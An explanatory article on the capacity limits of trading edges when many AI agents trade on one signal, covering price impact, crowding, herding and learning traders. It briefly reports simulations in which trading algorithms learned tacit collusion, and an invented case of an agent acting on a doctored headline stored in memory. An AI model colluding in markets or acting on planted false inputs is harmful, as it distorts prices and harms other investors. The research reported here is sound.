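# The capacity limits of informational edges when AI agents trade at scale

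## What an informational edge is and why it can run out

An informational edge is knowledge, or a reading of public information, that lets a trader predict a price better than the market does. Traders also call it alpha, and they measure it as the return they expect beyond what they would earn for bearing ordinary market risk. An edge runs out with use because buying an underpriced share pushes its price up, which leaves less profit for the next purchase. Only a limited amount of money can therefore profit from any single edge. AI makes this limit more pressing because thousands of traders can now rent the same software, which can read a company announcement, judge it and place an order with no person involved.

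### One headline, one buyer

Suppose a company's shares trade at $20.00 when it announces a large new contract. The contract makes each share worth $20.20, but the price has not moved yet. A program reads the headline, judges the news good and buys. Its edge is 20 cents a share, or 1 percent, which traders would call 100 basis points (hundredths of one percent). If a rise in the whole stock market that afternoon lifts the shares a few cents further, those cents are not part of the edge, because anyone who held ordinary shares earned something similar.

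To buy, the program sends an order, an instruction to a broker or exchange to buy or sell a given number of shares. It may not get all of them at $20.00. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor bulletin *Understanding Order Types* gives the example of an order for 1,000 shares at $3.00. Too few shares are on offer at $3.00, so half the order executes at that price and half at a higher one. Price impact is the change in price that a trader's own buying or selling causes. A stock's liquidity is how much of it a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. The Brookings Institution primer *Market liquidity* notes that the loss from moving the price often exceeds more visible costs, such as the broker's commission.

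Say that in this company's shares every 1,000 the program buys add one cent to the average price it pays. (Real price impact does not grow along so straight a line.) The program then faces these choices:

| Shares bought | Average price paid | Profit per share | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20.01 | 19 cents | $190 |
| 5,000 | $20.05 | 15 cents | $750 |
| 10,000 | $20.10 | 10 cents | $1,000 |
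| 15,000 | $20.15 | 5 cents | $750 |
| 20,000 | $20.20 | 0 | $0 |

Capacity is the amount of money that can trade on an edge before price impact uses up the profit. Here it is about $400,000, the cost of 20,000 shares. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014), a paper on combining many trading signals, instead defines capacity as the level of investment where total profit peaks, which is about $200,000 in the table. At that point, the last share the program buys costs $20.20, exactly what it is worth. The paper also explains that capacity is limited only when a cost grows faster than the trade, as price impact does. If the only cost were a commission that took the same fraction of every dollar, a trade that was profitable at a small size would be profitable at any size.

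The forecast is correct in every row of the table, since the shares are always worth $20.20. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) shows formally that a forecast can be real and profitable at small size while the best position to take on it remains finite. In *The Capacity of Trading Strategies*, Thesmar and Landier find that performance falls more slowly with size for liquid stocks and for signals that last.

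Real headline edges are smaller than 100 basis points and harder to collect. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 US companies were good or bad news. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended, so that data did not include the outcomes. GPT-4's answers matched the direction of the first price reaction on about 90 percent of days, but a reader of the headlines could not have traded on that jump. The tradable part was a slower drift in the same direction over the next day or two. Buying shares on good overnight news and betting against them on bad news earned an average of 34 basis points a day before trading costs. Only traders with very low costs could have kept much of that, such as market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day.

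That strategy needed both long and short positions. A trader who is long owns a share and gains when it rises. A trader who expects a fall can go short, which the SEC's *Stock Purchases and Sales* describes as generally selling a stock one does not own, in the hope of buying it back for less. Either kind of trader can add leverage, which means trading with borrowed money. If the program buys shares with $20,000 of its own and $20,000 borrowed from its broker, a 1 percent rise earns 2 percent on its own money and a 1 percent fall loses 2 percent, before interest. The broker holds the account as security for the loan and can force a sale when losses mount.

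Investors can raise almost any strategy's return by borrowing, so they compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the return varies. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that the Sharpe ratio of their GPT-4 strategy fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 1.22 in the first five months of 2024, while use of such models grew sharply. They call this only suggestive evidence that adoption caused the fall.

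### A thousand buyers

Suppose a thousand programs read the headline about the contract. If they arrive one after another, buy ten shares each and stop when the price reaches $20.20, they make $1,000 in total, of which the first five hundred make $750. If they all order twenty shares at once, before any of them can see the price move, they pay $20.20 on average and make nothing.

The programs can run into several problems that people often confuse. Capacity would limit a single buyer with no competitors, even if its edge never weakened. Alpha decay is the shrinking of an edge's return over time, and it doesn't require a second buyer either. Suppose that next year the company files its contracts with the regulator an hour before the news sites report them. The lone program now finds the price at $20.15 when the headline appears, and its edge has dropped from 100 basis points to about 25. Something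 like this happened to a much older edge, short-term trend-following, which means buying what has recently risen and selling what has recently fallen. Its profits went flat after 2008. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) recalculated them assuming no delay and no trading costs, and they still did not recover. The signal itself had therefore weakened, and neither capacity nor crowding explains the loss.

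Crowding occurs when many traders hold the same positions. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) points out that someone sold every share the crowd bought, so a crowd can only be part of the market. Its members compete for the same return, push up one another's trading costs, and compete to exit. If they use leverage, one forced sale lowers the price and can force the next. All this can happen among a thousand programs that have no information about one another.

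Herding, by contrast, requires copying. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, say that an investor herds when seeing what others do reverses a decision she would otherwise have made. When the programs each read the headline and bought, they showed what the paper calls "spurious herding", because they reached the same decision separately from the same news. A program that judged the headline worthless but bought because it saw others buying would be herding. So would a program that liked the headline but stayed out because others had, though this kind of herding leaves no shared position to unwind. In a simple model they review, investors choose in turn and see only earlier choices. Copying takes over once investors who bought outnumber those who declined by two. When each investor's private hint is right 55 percent of the time, the group ends up copying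 the wrong choice about 43 percent of the time. The model fits a stock market poorly because it holds the price fixed, whereas early buyers in a stock market raise the price for those who follow. Bikhchandani and Sharma also warn that it may never be possible to distinguish copying from a shared reaction to news using trading records.

Model monoculture is the reliance of many traders on the same or similar AI models, which makes their errors alike. Danielsson's lecture slides on the financial system, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), list correlated positions from firms using the same models among the common worries about AI. But a thousand programs could apply one model to a thousand different companies and share only the model's blind spots. Programs running on different models could also end up in one crowded trade because they all read the same contract correctly. Different models don't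 always agree, however. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave six leading language models a headline about the cinema chain AMC selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture. Four called it good for the next day's share price and two called it bad.

Tacit collusion, in which programs hold back without agreeing to, has the opposite effect from a rush to buy. If only two programs are trading, at the same average price, and each buys 5,000 shares, they split the maximum combined profit of $1,000. Either one could raise its own profit from $500 to $562.50 by buying 7,500 shares, which would cut the other's to $375. If both keep holding back, the price stays below what the news justifies. Goldstein (2026), a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reports simulations in which trading algorithms came to trade less aggressively against one another and earned more than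 they would have by competing.

### Private information and better reading

Some edges come from private information, which other traders do not have. A fund that surveyed the company's customers might have guessed the contract weeks before the announcement. Other edges come from public information that a trader reads sooner or understands better. Our program's edge is of this second kind, because anyone could read the headline.

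AI mostly widens access to this kind of edge. A language model cannot supply a fact that nobody has disclosed to it, but it can give almost anyone a competent reading of public information at low cost. Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy required only a question in plain English, with no financial training data or statistical expertise. The drift they measured was small after earnings reports and clinical trial results, which prices adjusted to at once, and larger after news that is harder to interpret, such as company insiders trading their own shares. If those prices adjusted slowly because few traders could interpret the news well, the edge will not last long once everyone has access to that skill.

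Interpreting news accurately is also of little use to a trader who reads it late. Feng (2026) found in *Track or Follow?* that 72 percent of earnings news items on the web appeared after the company's own filing. A language model's judgments of news had a correlation of 0.119 with the price reaction around the announcement, but only 0.023 with the price reaction measured from the first trade after the news item appeared. A correlation of zero means no relation, and one means perfect agreement.

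Private information still matters, because it leaks into prices. When the fund that surveyed customers buys, the price rises a little, and a program that watches only prices can respond. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical market in which human traders receive private signals and AI traders see only the price. In this market, the most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders because they see both the price and their own signal.

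### Three kinds of AI trader

The oldest kind of AI trader is a statistical model that produces signals, which are forecasts that people or separate software use to decide what to trade. It takes in numbers, such as past returns, company accounts or text that another program has converted into numbers, and fits them to what prices did afterwards. A model of this kind might rate the contract headline highly because similar wording came before price rises in the past, so it needs enough past data to learn from. Lopez-Lira and Tang trained such models on six months of returns at a time. The best-known version reached a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 with 105,742 overnight headlines, but only 1.71 with 26,109 daytime headlines. GPT-4, with no training on returns, reached 2.63 on the daytime set.

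A reinforcement-learning trader learns by trial and error which trades earn most, and it doesn't need to process language. In the common version, Q-learning, the program keeps a table of the payoff it expects from each action in each situation. After each trade, it adjusts the table to reflect the result. It mostly chooses what has worked but sometimes tries something else. Such a trader might learn that a certain pattern of price rises tends to continue without ever seeing the headline. It can also learn the effect of its own orders, as the traders do in *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), which trains them on ten US stocks. But experience can mislead it. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund. Each loss slightly lowered the value the Q-learning investors placed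 on staying in, until all of them withdrew even from a sound fund.

An LLM trading agent is software in which a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, reads information, decides on trades and can place orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which the agent takes in market news, stores past experience, reasons, trades and adapts to the outcome. Memory distinguishes the agent from a program that scores one headline and keeps no record of it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented case to illustrate the danger of memory. An agent reads a doctored headline about the chipmaker Nvidia, stores the belief that the company's outlook is good, and buys shares two days later and again two days after that.

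Language-model agents built on the same model can also behave differently. In the fund simulation by Anand and colleagues, identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do when the fund's health was middling, and some withdrew while others stayed. It is harder to tell from the literature how such agents would perform at scale. Xia and colleagues count 80 tested trading systems but found explicit trading costs reported for only 47, and a test that leaves out costs cannot measure capacity. Some developers now use reinforcement learning to tune language models on trading profits, so the categories also overlap.

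The evidence on all three needs to show whether profit per agent shrinks as more agents trade on the same information, how fast it shrinks, and whether the market becomes more accurate, more fragile, or both. In the theoretical market of Dou and colleagues, profit per agent falls to zero as the number of AI traders grows without limit, but this tells us little about how much profit would remain with a realistic number of traders. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which language-model agents brought prices closer to fair value, and concludes that their agreement helps when the information they share is accurate. A thousand programs reading a true headline would move the share price to $20.20 sooner than one program could. If the headline were false, they would move the price there just as quickly, then all try to sell once the error became clear.

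## The arithmetic of price impact when many traders share one signal

In the headline example, every 1,000 shares the program bought added one cent to its average price. Large orders in real markets cost less than that rule implies, because each additional share moves the price slightly less than the one before. Traders and researchers usually describe this pattern with the square-root law of price impact. Anyone who knows a stock's trading volume and volatility can use it to estimate how many dollars an edge can earn, and how much less it earns once several traders find it.

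### The square-root law

A trader who wants a large position rarely sends one order. Software splits the purchase into small orders and works through them over minutes or hours. Researchers call the whole purchase a metaorder. The square-root law gives the average price change between the start and the end of a metaorder, which is its peak impact:

peak impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

A purchase moves the price by roughly Yσ√(Q/V), where Q is the amount the trader buys, V is the total amount traded in that stock in a day, σ is the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of its price move in a day), and Y is a constant near 1 that researchers estimate from data. A purchase four times as large therefore moves the price only twice as far. Bouchaud (2022) points out in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* that even buying 1 percent of a day's volume moves the price by about a tenth of its daily volatility,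 ten times what a proportional rule would give.

The first small orders execute near the starting price, and the price then climbs along the same square-root curve until the metaorder ends. The average height of √x between 0 and 1 is 2/3, so the average cost per share is two thirds of the peak impact. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) gives the general rule that if impact grows as size to the power δ, the average cost is the peak impact divided by 1 + δ. When impact is proportional to size, the average cost is half the peak.

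The evidence for the law is unusually broad for finance. Bouchaud, who works at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, lists studies of shares, futures, currencies, options and Bitcoin, from before and after electronic traders took over most market making. The fund also placed random trades as an experiment in 2010 and 2011, and their short-term impact matched that of its ordinary trades, so an order moves the price whether or not the trader has any information.

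The most complete test of the square-root law is Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which tracked every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. The exponent, which should be 0.5 if the law is right, averaged 0.489 across 2,299 cases, with a standard deviation of 0.071. (A stock counts as two cases if it was actively traded both before and after a change to the exchange's systems in 2015.) Estimates from simulated price records in which the law held exactly scattered almost as much, which suggests that the spread is mostly estimation error rather than real differences between stocks. Across 1,293 individual traders, the exponent averaged 0.493. The average value of Y across stocks was 0.842.

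A smaller test, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026), finds the law in recent US trading. It used the public record of orders for Apple shares on Nasdaq between December 2024 and August 2025. That record does not identify traders, so Vasaikar treated each run of mostly buying or mostly selling as one metaorder and found 1,012 of them in the first 20 trading days. The estimated exponent was 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. With the exponent fixed at one half, Y was 0.69. These runs probably mix several traders' orders, which inflates Y, and Vasaikar offers 0.34 as a corrected figure. The interval rules out impact proportional to size but is too wide to distinguish a square root from similar curves, and the test covers only one very heavily traded stock.

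The square-root law fits less well for very small and very large orders. Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond the square root*, studied almost seven million US metaorders from 2007 to 2009. A square root fitted well across only about two orders of magnitude in size, while a logarithm fitted across almost five. *Crossover from linear to square-Root market impact* (2018) finds that the law works well for orders of roughly 0.1 to 10 percent of a day's volume, and that smaller orders have impact nearly proportional to their size. Above 10 percent, measured impact levels off or even falls. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, suspect that this happens because some traders buy more when the price happens to be dropping, so it is not good evidence that huge orders are cheap.

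*The amazing power of dimensional analysis* (Pohl, Ristig and colleagues, 2017) derives the square root from units of measurement and the effect of a dividend. Suppose that impact, as a percentage of the price, depends only on the order size Q, the share price, the daily volume V and the volatility σ. Changing units, from dollars to cents or from days to hours, cannot change that percentage, so impact can depend only on the combination σ² × Q ÷ V. If the company then pays out half its equity as dividends, the share price halves, and both volatility and percentage impact double. Impact therefore doubles when σ² quadruples, so it must be proportional to the square root of σ² × Q ÷ V. This result holds only if no other quantity matters. If a fifth is relevant, such as the cost of preparing the order, many other curves become possible.

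The economic explanation of the square-root law remains in dispute. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, argues from the fact that past price moves barely predict future ones. If a trader's buying left a predictable trail, others would trade on it until it disappeared, so each trader's impact should itself resemble a random walk, whose typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, reply that a random walk's typical distance does not determine its average direction. They argue that getting from one to the other would require other traders to infer from anonymous trades when a metaorder began and who sent it. They also construct a market with unpredictable prices in which the impact of a single isolated metaorder does not follow the square root. Neither side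 doubts the measurements, which show that two orders of equal size have about the same impact even if one takes 0.1 percent of the market's trading while it runs and the other takes 1 percent. This matters for capacity because it means that trading more slowly doesn't reduce an order's peak impact.

Bonart's theory also implies that impact is closer to proportional when a trader acts on strong short-term information. A headline edge comes from this kind of information, so the results below use both curves.

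### One trader's capacity

Suppose a program correctly judges that a stock is 20 basis points too cheap. The stock's daily volatility is 2 percent, or 200 basis points, its daily volume is $1 billion, and Y is 1. Suppose also that the price later settles exactly 20 basis points above where it started and the program can sell there at no cost.

Its profit is the amount it buys, multiplied by the edge less the average cost:

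profit = Q × (20 basis points − ⅔ × peak impact)

The program spends each additional dollar at the current price, so it should keep buying until the peak impact equals its edge. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019) derive this stopping rule in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*. Peak impact is 200 × √(Q ÷ $1 billion) basis points, where Q is the dollar amount bought. It reaches the 20-basis-point edge when Q is $10 million, or 1 percent of daily volume. The average cost is then 13.3 basis points, so the program keeps 6.7 basis points on $10 million, or about $6,700.

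If it buys more than $10 million, its profit falls. At a peak impact of 30 basis points, the average cost is 20 basis points, which uses up the whole edge. The square root then equals 0.15, so the capacity is $22.5 million.

The best size in general is V × (edge ÷ (Y × σ))². Because of the square, halving the edge cuts the best size to a quarter and the profit to an eighth. The best size is just as sensitive to the estimate of Y. It would be about $14 million with the 0.842 that Sato and Kanazawa found, $21 million with Vasaikar's uncorrected figure for Apple, and about $87 million with the corrected one. Any dollar figure for a strategy's capacity therefore relies on a constant that could be wrong by enough to change the answer several times over. Y cancels out when comparing a single trader with many, so the shares of profit in the next part hold for any value of Y.

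Assuming a free exit is generous. If selling cost as much as buying, the program would do best with $2.5 million and earn about $1,670, and selling can cost far more when a whole crowd sells at once. Assuming that the price stays at its corrected level is reasonable if the forecast is correct, because the price should not fall back once it reflects the right value. Across about eight million institutional metaorders, Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues found that the price had given back about a third of the peak impact by the end of the day, and perhaps two thirds over several weeks, though the data became very noisy by then. But those metaorders mixed informed and uninformed trades, so the reversal need not apply to correct forecasts.

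Because price impact fades, a patient trader can buy more. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) fitted a model to about 190,000 metaorders in futures and found that the impact of past trades faded on a time scale of about a fifth of a day. If the edge will still be there at the end of the day, the trader should hold impact at two thirds of the edge, keep buying as earlier impact wears off, and finish with one larger purchase. By the paper's formula, a trader with a full day to do this can buy about 3.2 times as much as one who must buy all at once. A trader cannot wait this way if other programs will use up the edge within minutes.

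### Adding rivals

Suppose N traders hold the same forecast and buy over the same period, so they all pay the same average price. Each decides in advance how much to buy, taking the others' amounts as given. When one buys a little more, the average price rises for everyone. A lone trader would pay all of the extra cost, but one of ten equal traders pays only a tenth of it and the other nine pay the rest, so each buys more than would be best for the group.

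To find where this ends, write q for one trader's amount, Q for the total, α for the edge, and k for Y × σ ÷ √V, so that the average cost is ⅔k√Q. The trader's profit is q × (α − ⅔k√Q). It stops rising when the edge left on one more dollar equals the extra cost that dollar adds to the rest of the trader's order:

α − ⅔k√Q = q × k ÷ (3√Q)

If all the traders are alike, q is Q ÷ N, and the equation becomes ⅔k√Q × (1 + 1 ÷ 2N) = α. The average cost takes up 2N ÷ (2N + 1) of the edge, leaving a net edge of α ÷ (2N + 1). One trader keeps a third of the edge, and ten traders keep a twenty-first.

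In the example, ten traders who account for one another's trades buy $20.4 million in total. They keep less than one basis point of the original 20 and together earn about $1,940, or $194 each. The table compares them with traders who each buy $10 million, the most profitable amount for someone trading alone.

| Traders | Total bought when they allow for one another | Total profit | Total bought when each sizes as if alone | Total profit |
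|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million | $6,670 | $10 million | $6,670 |
| 2 | $14.4 million | $5,760 | $20 million | $2,290 |
| 3 | $16.5 million | $4,720 | $30 million | −$9,280 |
| 10 | $20.4 million | $1,940 | $100 million | −$221,600 |
| 100 | $22.3 million | $220 | beyond the law's range | n/a |

The group's profit turns into a loss once three traders each ignore the others' trades. Ten such traders together lose about $220,000, even though their forecast was correct. The exact loss is uncertain because their combined $100 million is 10 percent of daily volume, near the limit of the range where the price impact law holds.

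The result hardly depends on the square-root form of impact. If impact is instead proportional to size, as in the headline example, the net edge is α ÷ (N + 1), a formula that *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (Lee, 2025) also uses. Total profit is then 4N ÷ (N + 1)² times what one trader alone would earn. Ten traders together earn 33 percent of the single trader's profit under proportional impact and 29 percent under the square root. A hundred earn about 4 percent and 3 percent. Two programs in the headline example that don't hold back buy 6,667 shares each and earn $444 instead of $500. If traders each size as if alone, two are enough to eliminate the profit under proportional impact, slightly fewer than under the square root.

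Lee also shows that the number of traders using an edge cannot be inferred from its decline, because worsening opportunities can cause the same decline while the number of traders stays constant.

*Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for risk-averse traders who hold positions. A lone trader gains by anticipating its own effect on the price. As the number of such traders grows, this advantage shrinks until they behave like traders who take the price as given.

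All of this assumes that traders commit to a size before they see the price move. The news justifies a rise of 20 basis points, but the ten traders who allow for one another push the price up by 28.6 at the peak, and the ten who ignore one another push it up by 63. Traders who could watch the price and stop at the corrected level would share the full $6,670, but it is hard to tell when the price has reached that level. A stock with 2 percent daily volatility typically moves by nearly 80 basis points in an hour for reasons unrelated to the headline, which makes a rise of 20 hard to detect. Theory is also less developed for traders who respond to one another as they trade. *Closed-Loop Nash Competition for Liquidity* (2021) studies traders who share a signal and react when a rival departs from its expected course. It proves that a stable outcome exists if price impact is small enough.

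### Why identical agents share one capacity

A thousand small programs could escape the limit on one large trader if each had its own small impact, separate from the others'. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues tested whether impact works this way, and called the joint effect of simultaneous orders "co-impact". They used records of about 7.7 million institutional metaorders in US shares from January 2007 to June 2010, which let them see many investors trading the same stock on the same day.

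The fitted formula had an adjustable setting. At one end of its range, every metaorder had its own square-root impact and the impacts added up. At the other end, only the net total of buying minus selling mattered. The best fit was almost exactly at the net-total end, with an exponent of about one half. Prices therefore responded to investors' combined net buying, regardless of how it was divided among them. The formula explained only about a third of one percent of the variation in daily price moves, so the finding describes averages over a great many orders and cannot predict a particular stock's move on a particular day.

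If ten programs each buy $2 million of the stock in the example, their net order flow of $20 million moves the price by 28 basis points. Each program alone would move it by about 9, so adding the ten separate impacts would give 89. Every program pays an average of about 19 basis points. A trader who joins them to buy only $1,000 pays roughly the same, though that order would barely move the price on its own. Dividing the purchase among a thousand accounts does not change the capacity, which is still $22.5 million for all of them together.

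On days with several metaorders in the same stock, even very small ones appeared to have a noticeable impact. Bucci and colleagues attribute this to other investors trading in the same direction, so that a small buyer also paid for their impact. When traders have unrelated reasons, their purchases and sales largely cancel out, and each sees roughly the impact of its own order. The measured correlation between the directions of different managers' orders was only about 0.025, but that figure predates language models and comes from metaorders that made up about 5 percent of trading. Programs that query the same model about the same headline could agree far more often, and their orders would then add up instead of mostly cancelling.

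### Why some edge has to remain

As more rivals arrive, the net edge falls towards zero, but *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that it cannot reach zero as long as information costs something. If prices already reflected everything, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices could not reflect what no one had found out. In the paper's model, traders can pay to learn about an asset's value or try to infer it from the price for free. Random changes in supply keep the price from revealing everything. The market settles at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reveal enough information that further research isn't worthwhile, but little enough that those who did research can recover its cost.

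The model assumes a fixed cost of becoming informed and many traders too small to move the price on their own. Cheap AI analysis lowers the cost. The worked example shows by how much this could matter, if traders keep entering until the next one could not cover the cost of its analysis:

| Cost of analysing one headline | Traders who enter | Net edge that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 14 | 0.69 basis points |
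| $1 | 149 | 0.067 basis points |
| 1 cent | about 1,500 | 0.007 basis points |

Cutting the cost by a factor of 100 brings in roughly ten times as many traders and leaves about a tenth of the edge. In the last row, each program buys about $15,000 of stock to earn a cent, so any commission would have stopped it from trading. Once reading is nearly free, the remaining edge depends on other expenses, such as fast data, trading fees and the people who supervise the software. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument still holds, but it then implies a return on those expenses rather than on reading the news well.

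### How quickly rivals use up an edge

The arithmetic so far treats the trade as a single event, but a trader with a lasting informational advantage can also choose when to use it. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with one insider who knows what an asset will be worth, noise traders who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, and competing market makers. The market makers see only the total flow of orders, so they cannot tell the insider's orders from the rest. They raise the price when buying exceeds selling, in case the insider is behind it. The insider trades gradually, hidden among the noise traders, and the information enters the price a little at a time. The model makes impact proportional to order size, which is not true of real metaorders, but the reasons for trading slowly do not depend on that.

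Several insiders with the same information trade very differently from a single insider. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) lets them trade repeatedly in Kyle's market. Each insider knows that rivals will take any profit it leaves for later, so they all trade aggressively at the start, and most of their shared information reaches the price very quickly. As the time between rounds of trading shrinks towards zero, the price reflects all of that information immediately.

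Price impact also changes when insiders compete, but the worked example held Y fixed. In a version of this market with high-speed traders, *Inventory Management for High-Frequency Trading with Imperfect Competition* (2018) finds that k traders who share one signal respond to it √k times as strongly in total as they would if they coordinated. Dealers can then break even while charging less to trade, and price impact is multiplied by 2√k ÷ (1 + k). With ten traders, the group trades 3.2 times as hard and impact falls to 57 percent of what it would be if they coordinated. The insiders' profit in Kyle's market comes from the noise traders, who lose in proportion to price impact. In a single round of trading, ten insiders together therefore keep 57 percent of the lone insider's profit, compared with 33 percent when impact stays fixed. Whether dealers would charge less when crowds of AI agents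 trade on the same headline is an open question, since dealers would first have to learn that those agents compete.

Insiders have less reason to trade quickly when their information differs. *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders* (Back, Cao and Willard, 2000) models insiders whose signals overlap only partly. They compete hard on the information they share, then trade slowly on what only they know to avoid revealing it. After some point, the price reflects less information than it would if a single insider knew everything. Near the end of trading, so much information is still private that market makers become wary of trading at all, and liquidity dries up.

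AI analysis could push a market towards either result. A thousand programs that run the same model on the same filing resemble the insiders of Holden and Subrahmanyam, and their edge might last only moments. Programs that use different models or their own data resemble those of Back, Cao and Willard. Competition would then quickly use up the edge from the information they share, while the edge from their private information would fade more slowly. Both papers assume that each trader knows how many rivals it has, knows how closely their information matches its own, and works out its best response. Programs that learn by trial and error may or may not reach these outcomes.

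All these models also assume that market makers lack the insiders' information. That assumption fits a corporate secret much better than a headline, because a market maker can run the same language model on the headline and change its prices before anyone trades. The edge would then vanish before any of the thousand programs profited from it.

### Not knowing how many others hold the trade

The traders in the example who allowed for one another had to know that there were ten of them. Stein (2009), in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, examined what happens when traders don't know how many others are making the same trade. He distinguished strategies with an anchor from those without one. A trader who thinks a share is worth $20.20 has an anchor. If others have already bought, the price is closer to $20.20, so the trade is less attractive and the trader can stop. A trader who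 buys whatever has recently risen has no such figure, so other people's buying makes the trade look better, and the price doesn't show how crowded it is. In this second case, Stein argued, more money in the hands of sophisticated investors can drive prices away from fair value. He also pointed out that each investor who borrows ignores the risk that its own forced sale poses to the others.

A language model can supply either kind of signal. The good-or-bad verdicts that Lopez-Lira and Tang collected from GPT-4 don't include a price at which to stop trading. A program that asks for an estimate of value has such a price, although everyone who uses the same model may share the same mistaken estimate. A trader can also give a popular model the headline to predict which way its other users are likely to trade, but can't learn from the answer how many of them there are or how much money they have.

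Underestimating the number of rivals costs a trader more than overestimating it. In the worked example, a trader who expects nine rivals but turns out to be alone buys only $2 million and earns about $2,850, roughly $3,800 less than it could have made. If ten traders each believe they are alone, each loses about $22,000. Hey and colleagues found a similar imbalance for a single trader with the wrong impact curve. A trader who overestimated the cost of large orders gave up some profit, while one who underestimated it could lose money on an accurate signal.

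## Models of AI traders that learn the same strategy

Calculating the best order size requires guessing how many rivals hold the same trade. A program that learns by trial and error can avoid the guess, because its rivals' orders already affect the prices it pays and the profits it makes. Economists have built several model markets to study the results of this kind of learning. In some, every program learns the same rule and earns almost nothing from it. In others, a few programs learn to trade less and stay profitable.

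### Learning from prices alone

*The Limits of AI Trading*, which Dou and colleagues presented in July 2026, models a market where human traders have private signals and AI traders see only the price. The market has one asset, whose value changes at random each period, and each private signal is the true value plus a random error. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts. Humans and AI traders pay a trading cost of γ/2 times the square of the amount they trade, so each one's best trade is their estimate of the asset's value minus the price, divided by γ. No single trader is large enough to move the price.

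The AI traders use Q-learning, and the table each one keeps is a menu of rules that fix how much to buy at every possible price. After using a rule for one period, the trader updates the rule's score, called a Q-value:

new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × (profit just earned + d × highest score on the menu)

The learning rate w sets how much the latest result counts, and d sets how much future profit counts. The last term is the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect which rule scores highest. Without that term, a rule with a score of 5 that has just earned 15 moves up to 6 when the learning rate is 0.1. The trader chooses its next rule by Boltzmann exploration, which favours high scores but gives every rule some chance. If two rules have scores of 10 and 8 and a setting called the temperature is 2, the trader picks the higher-scoring rule 73 percent of the time. A higher temperature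 means more experimenting.

Dou and colleagues prove that AI traders with different starting scores and settings all converge, on average, on one rule. An investor without private information would choose the same rule after working out exactly how much the price reveals about the asset's value. Dou and colleagues call this algorithmic herding, though the programs only learn from the same prices and don't copy one another. The proof requires the learning rate to shrink slowly enough that learning continues and fast enough that luck averages out. The crowd's behaviour must also have only a weak effect on each rule's profit, relative to the temperature. The theorem therefore doesn't cover programs that have almost stopped experimenting in a market where the crowd's choices determine which rule is most profitable.

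Some algebra on the trading cost and the best trade shows why the paper's other main theorem holds, that crowding drives profit per AI trader to zero:

expected profit = (average squared error of the price − average squared error of the trader's estimate) ÷ 2γ

A trader profits only when their estimate of the value is more accurate than the price. As more AI traders apply the same rule, their orders push the price towards their shared estimate, and once the price reaches it they earn nothing. In the model, with a fixed number H of humans, each of A AI traders earns a profit proportional to 1 ÷ (H + A)², so their combined profit peaks when there are as many AI traders as humans, then shrinks. Total profit among rivals follows the same pattern under proportional price impact.

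Dou and colleagues illustrate the model with a population that is 40 percent AI traders, 30 percent fully rational humans and 30 percent humans who use their own signal correctly but ignore what the price reveals about everyone else's. Suppose the asset's value and the error in each private signal both have a standard deviation of 1, noise trading has a standard deviation of 0.1, and γ is 1. The price then has an average squared error of 0.208, and the traders do as follows:

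| Trader | Information used | Average squared error | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational human | Private signal and price | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| AI trader | Price | 0.200 | 0.004 |
| Human who ignores the price | Private signal | 0.500 | −0.146 |

With ten times as many AI traders, each would earn about 0.0002, which is 95 percent less than before, and the group would earn less than half as much in total.

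Fully rational humans see both the price and a private signal, which gives them an advantage over the AI traders that persists as more AI traders enter. Even an unlimited number of AI traders would cut a rational human's profit only from 0.021 to 0.017, because AI trading cannot put that person's own signal into the price. Rational humans also expect AI traders to draw conclusions from the price, so they trade less on their signals and leave the AI traders less to exploit.

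AI traders do better than humans who ignore the price only when the price is a more accurate guide than one person's private signal. The price pools many people's signals, but noise trading makes it less accurate. Humans don't need the price if their private signals are very accurate, and if the signals are very poor, they trade on them so cautiously that little information reaches the price. In the population above, AI traders do better when the error in private signals is between about 0.23 and 5.7 times the asset's own volatility. Doubling the noise trading narrows that range to between 0.56 and 2.4, and the range disappears once noise trading reaches about 0.25. Dou and colleagues prove that enough noise trading prevents AI traders from doing better in any mix of traders. Even where AI traders do better, most of the gap can come from human losses, as in the table.

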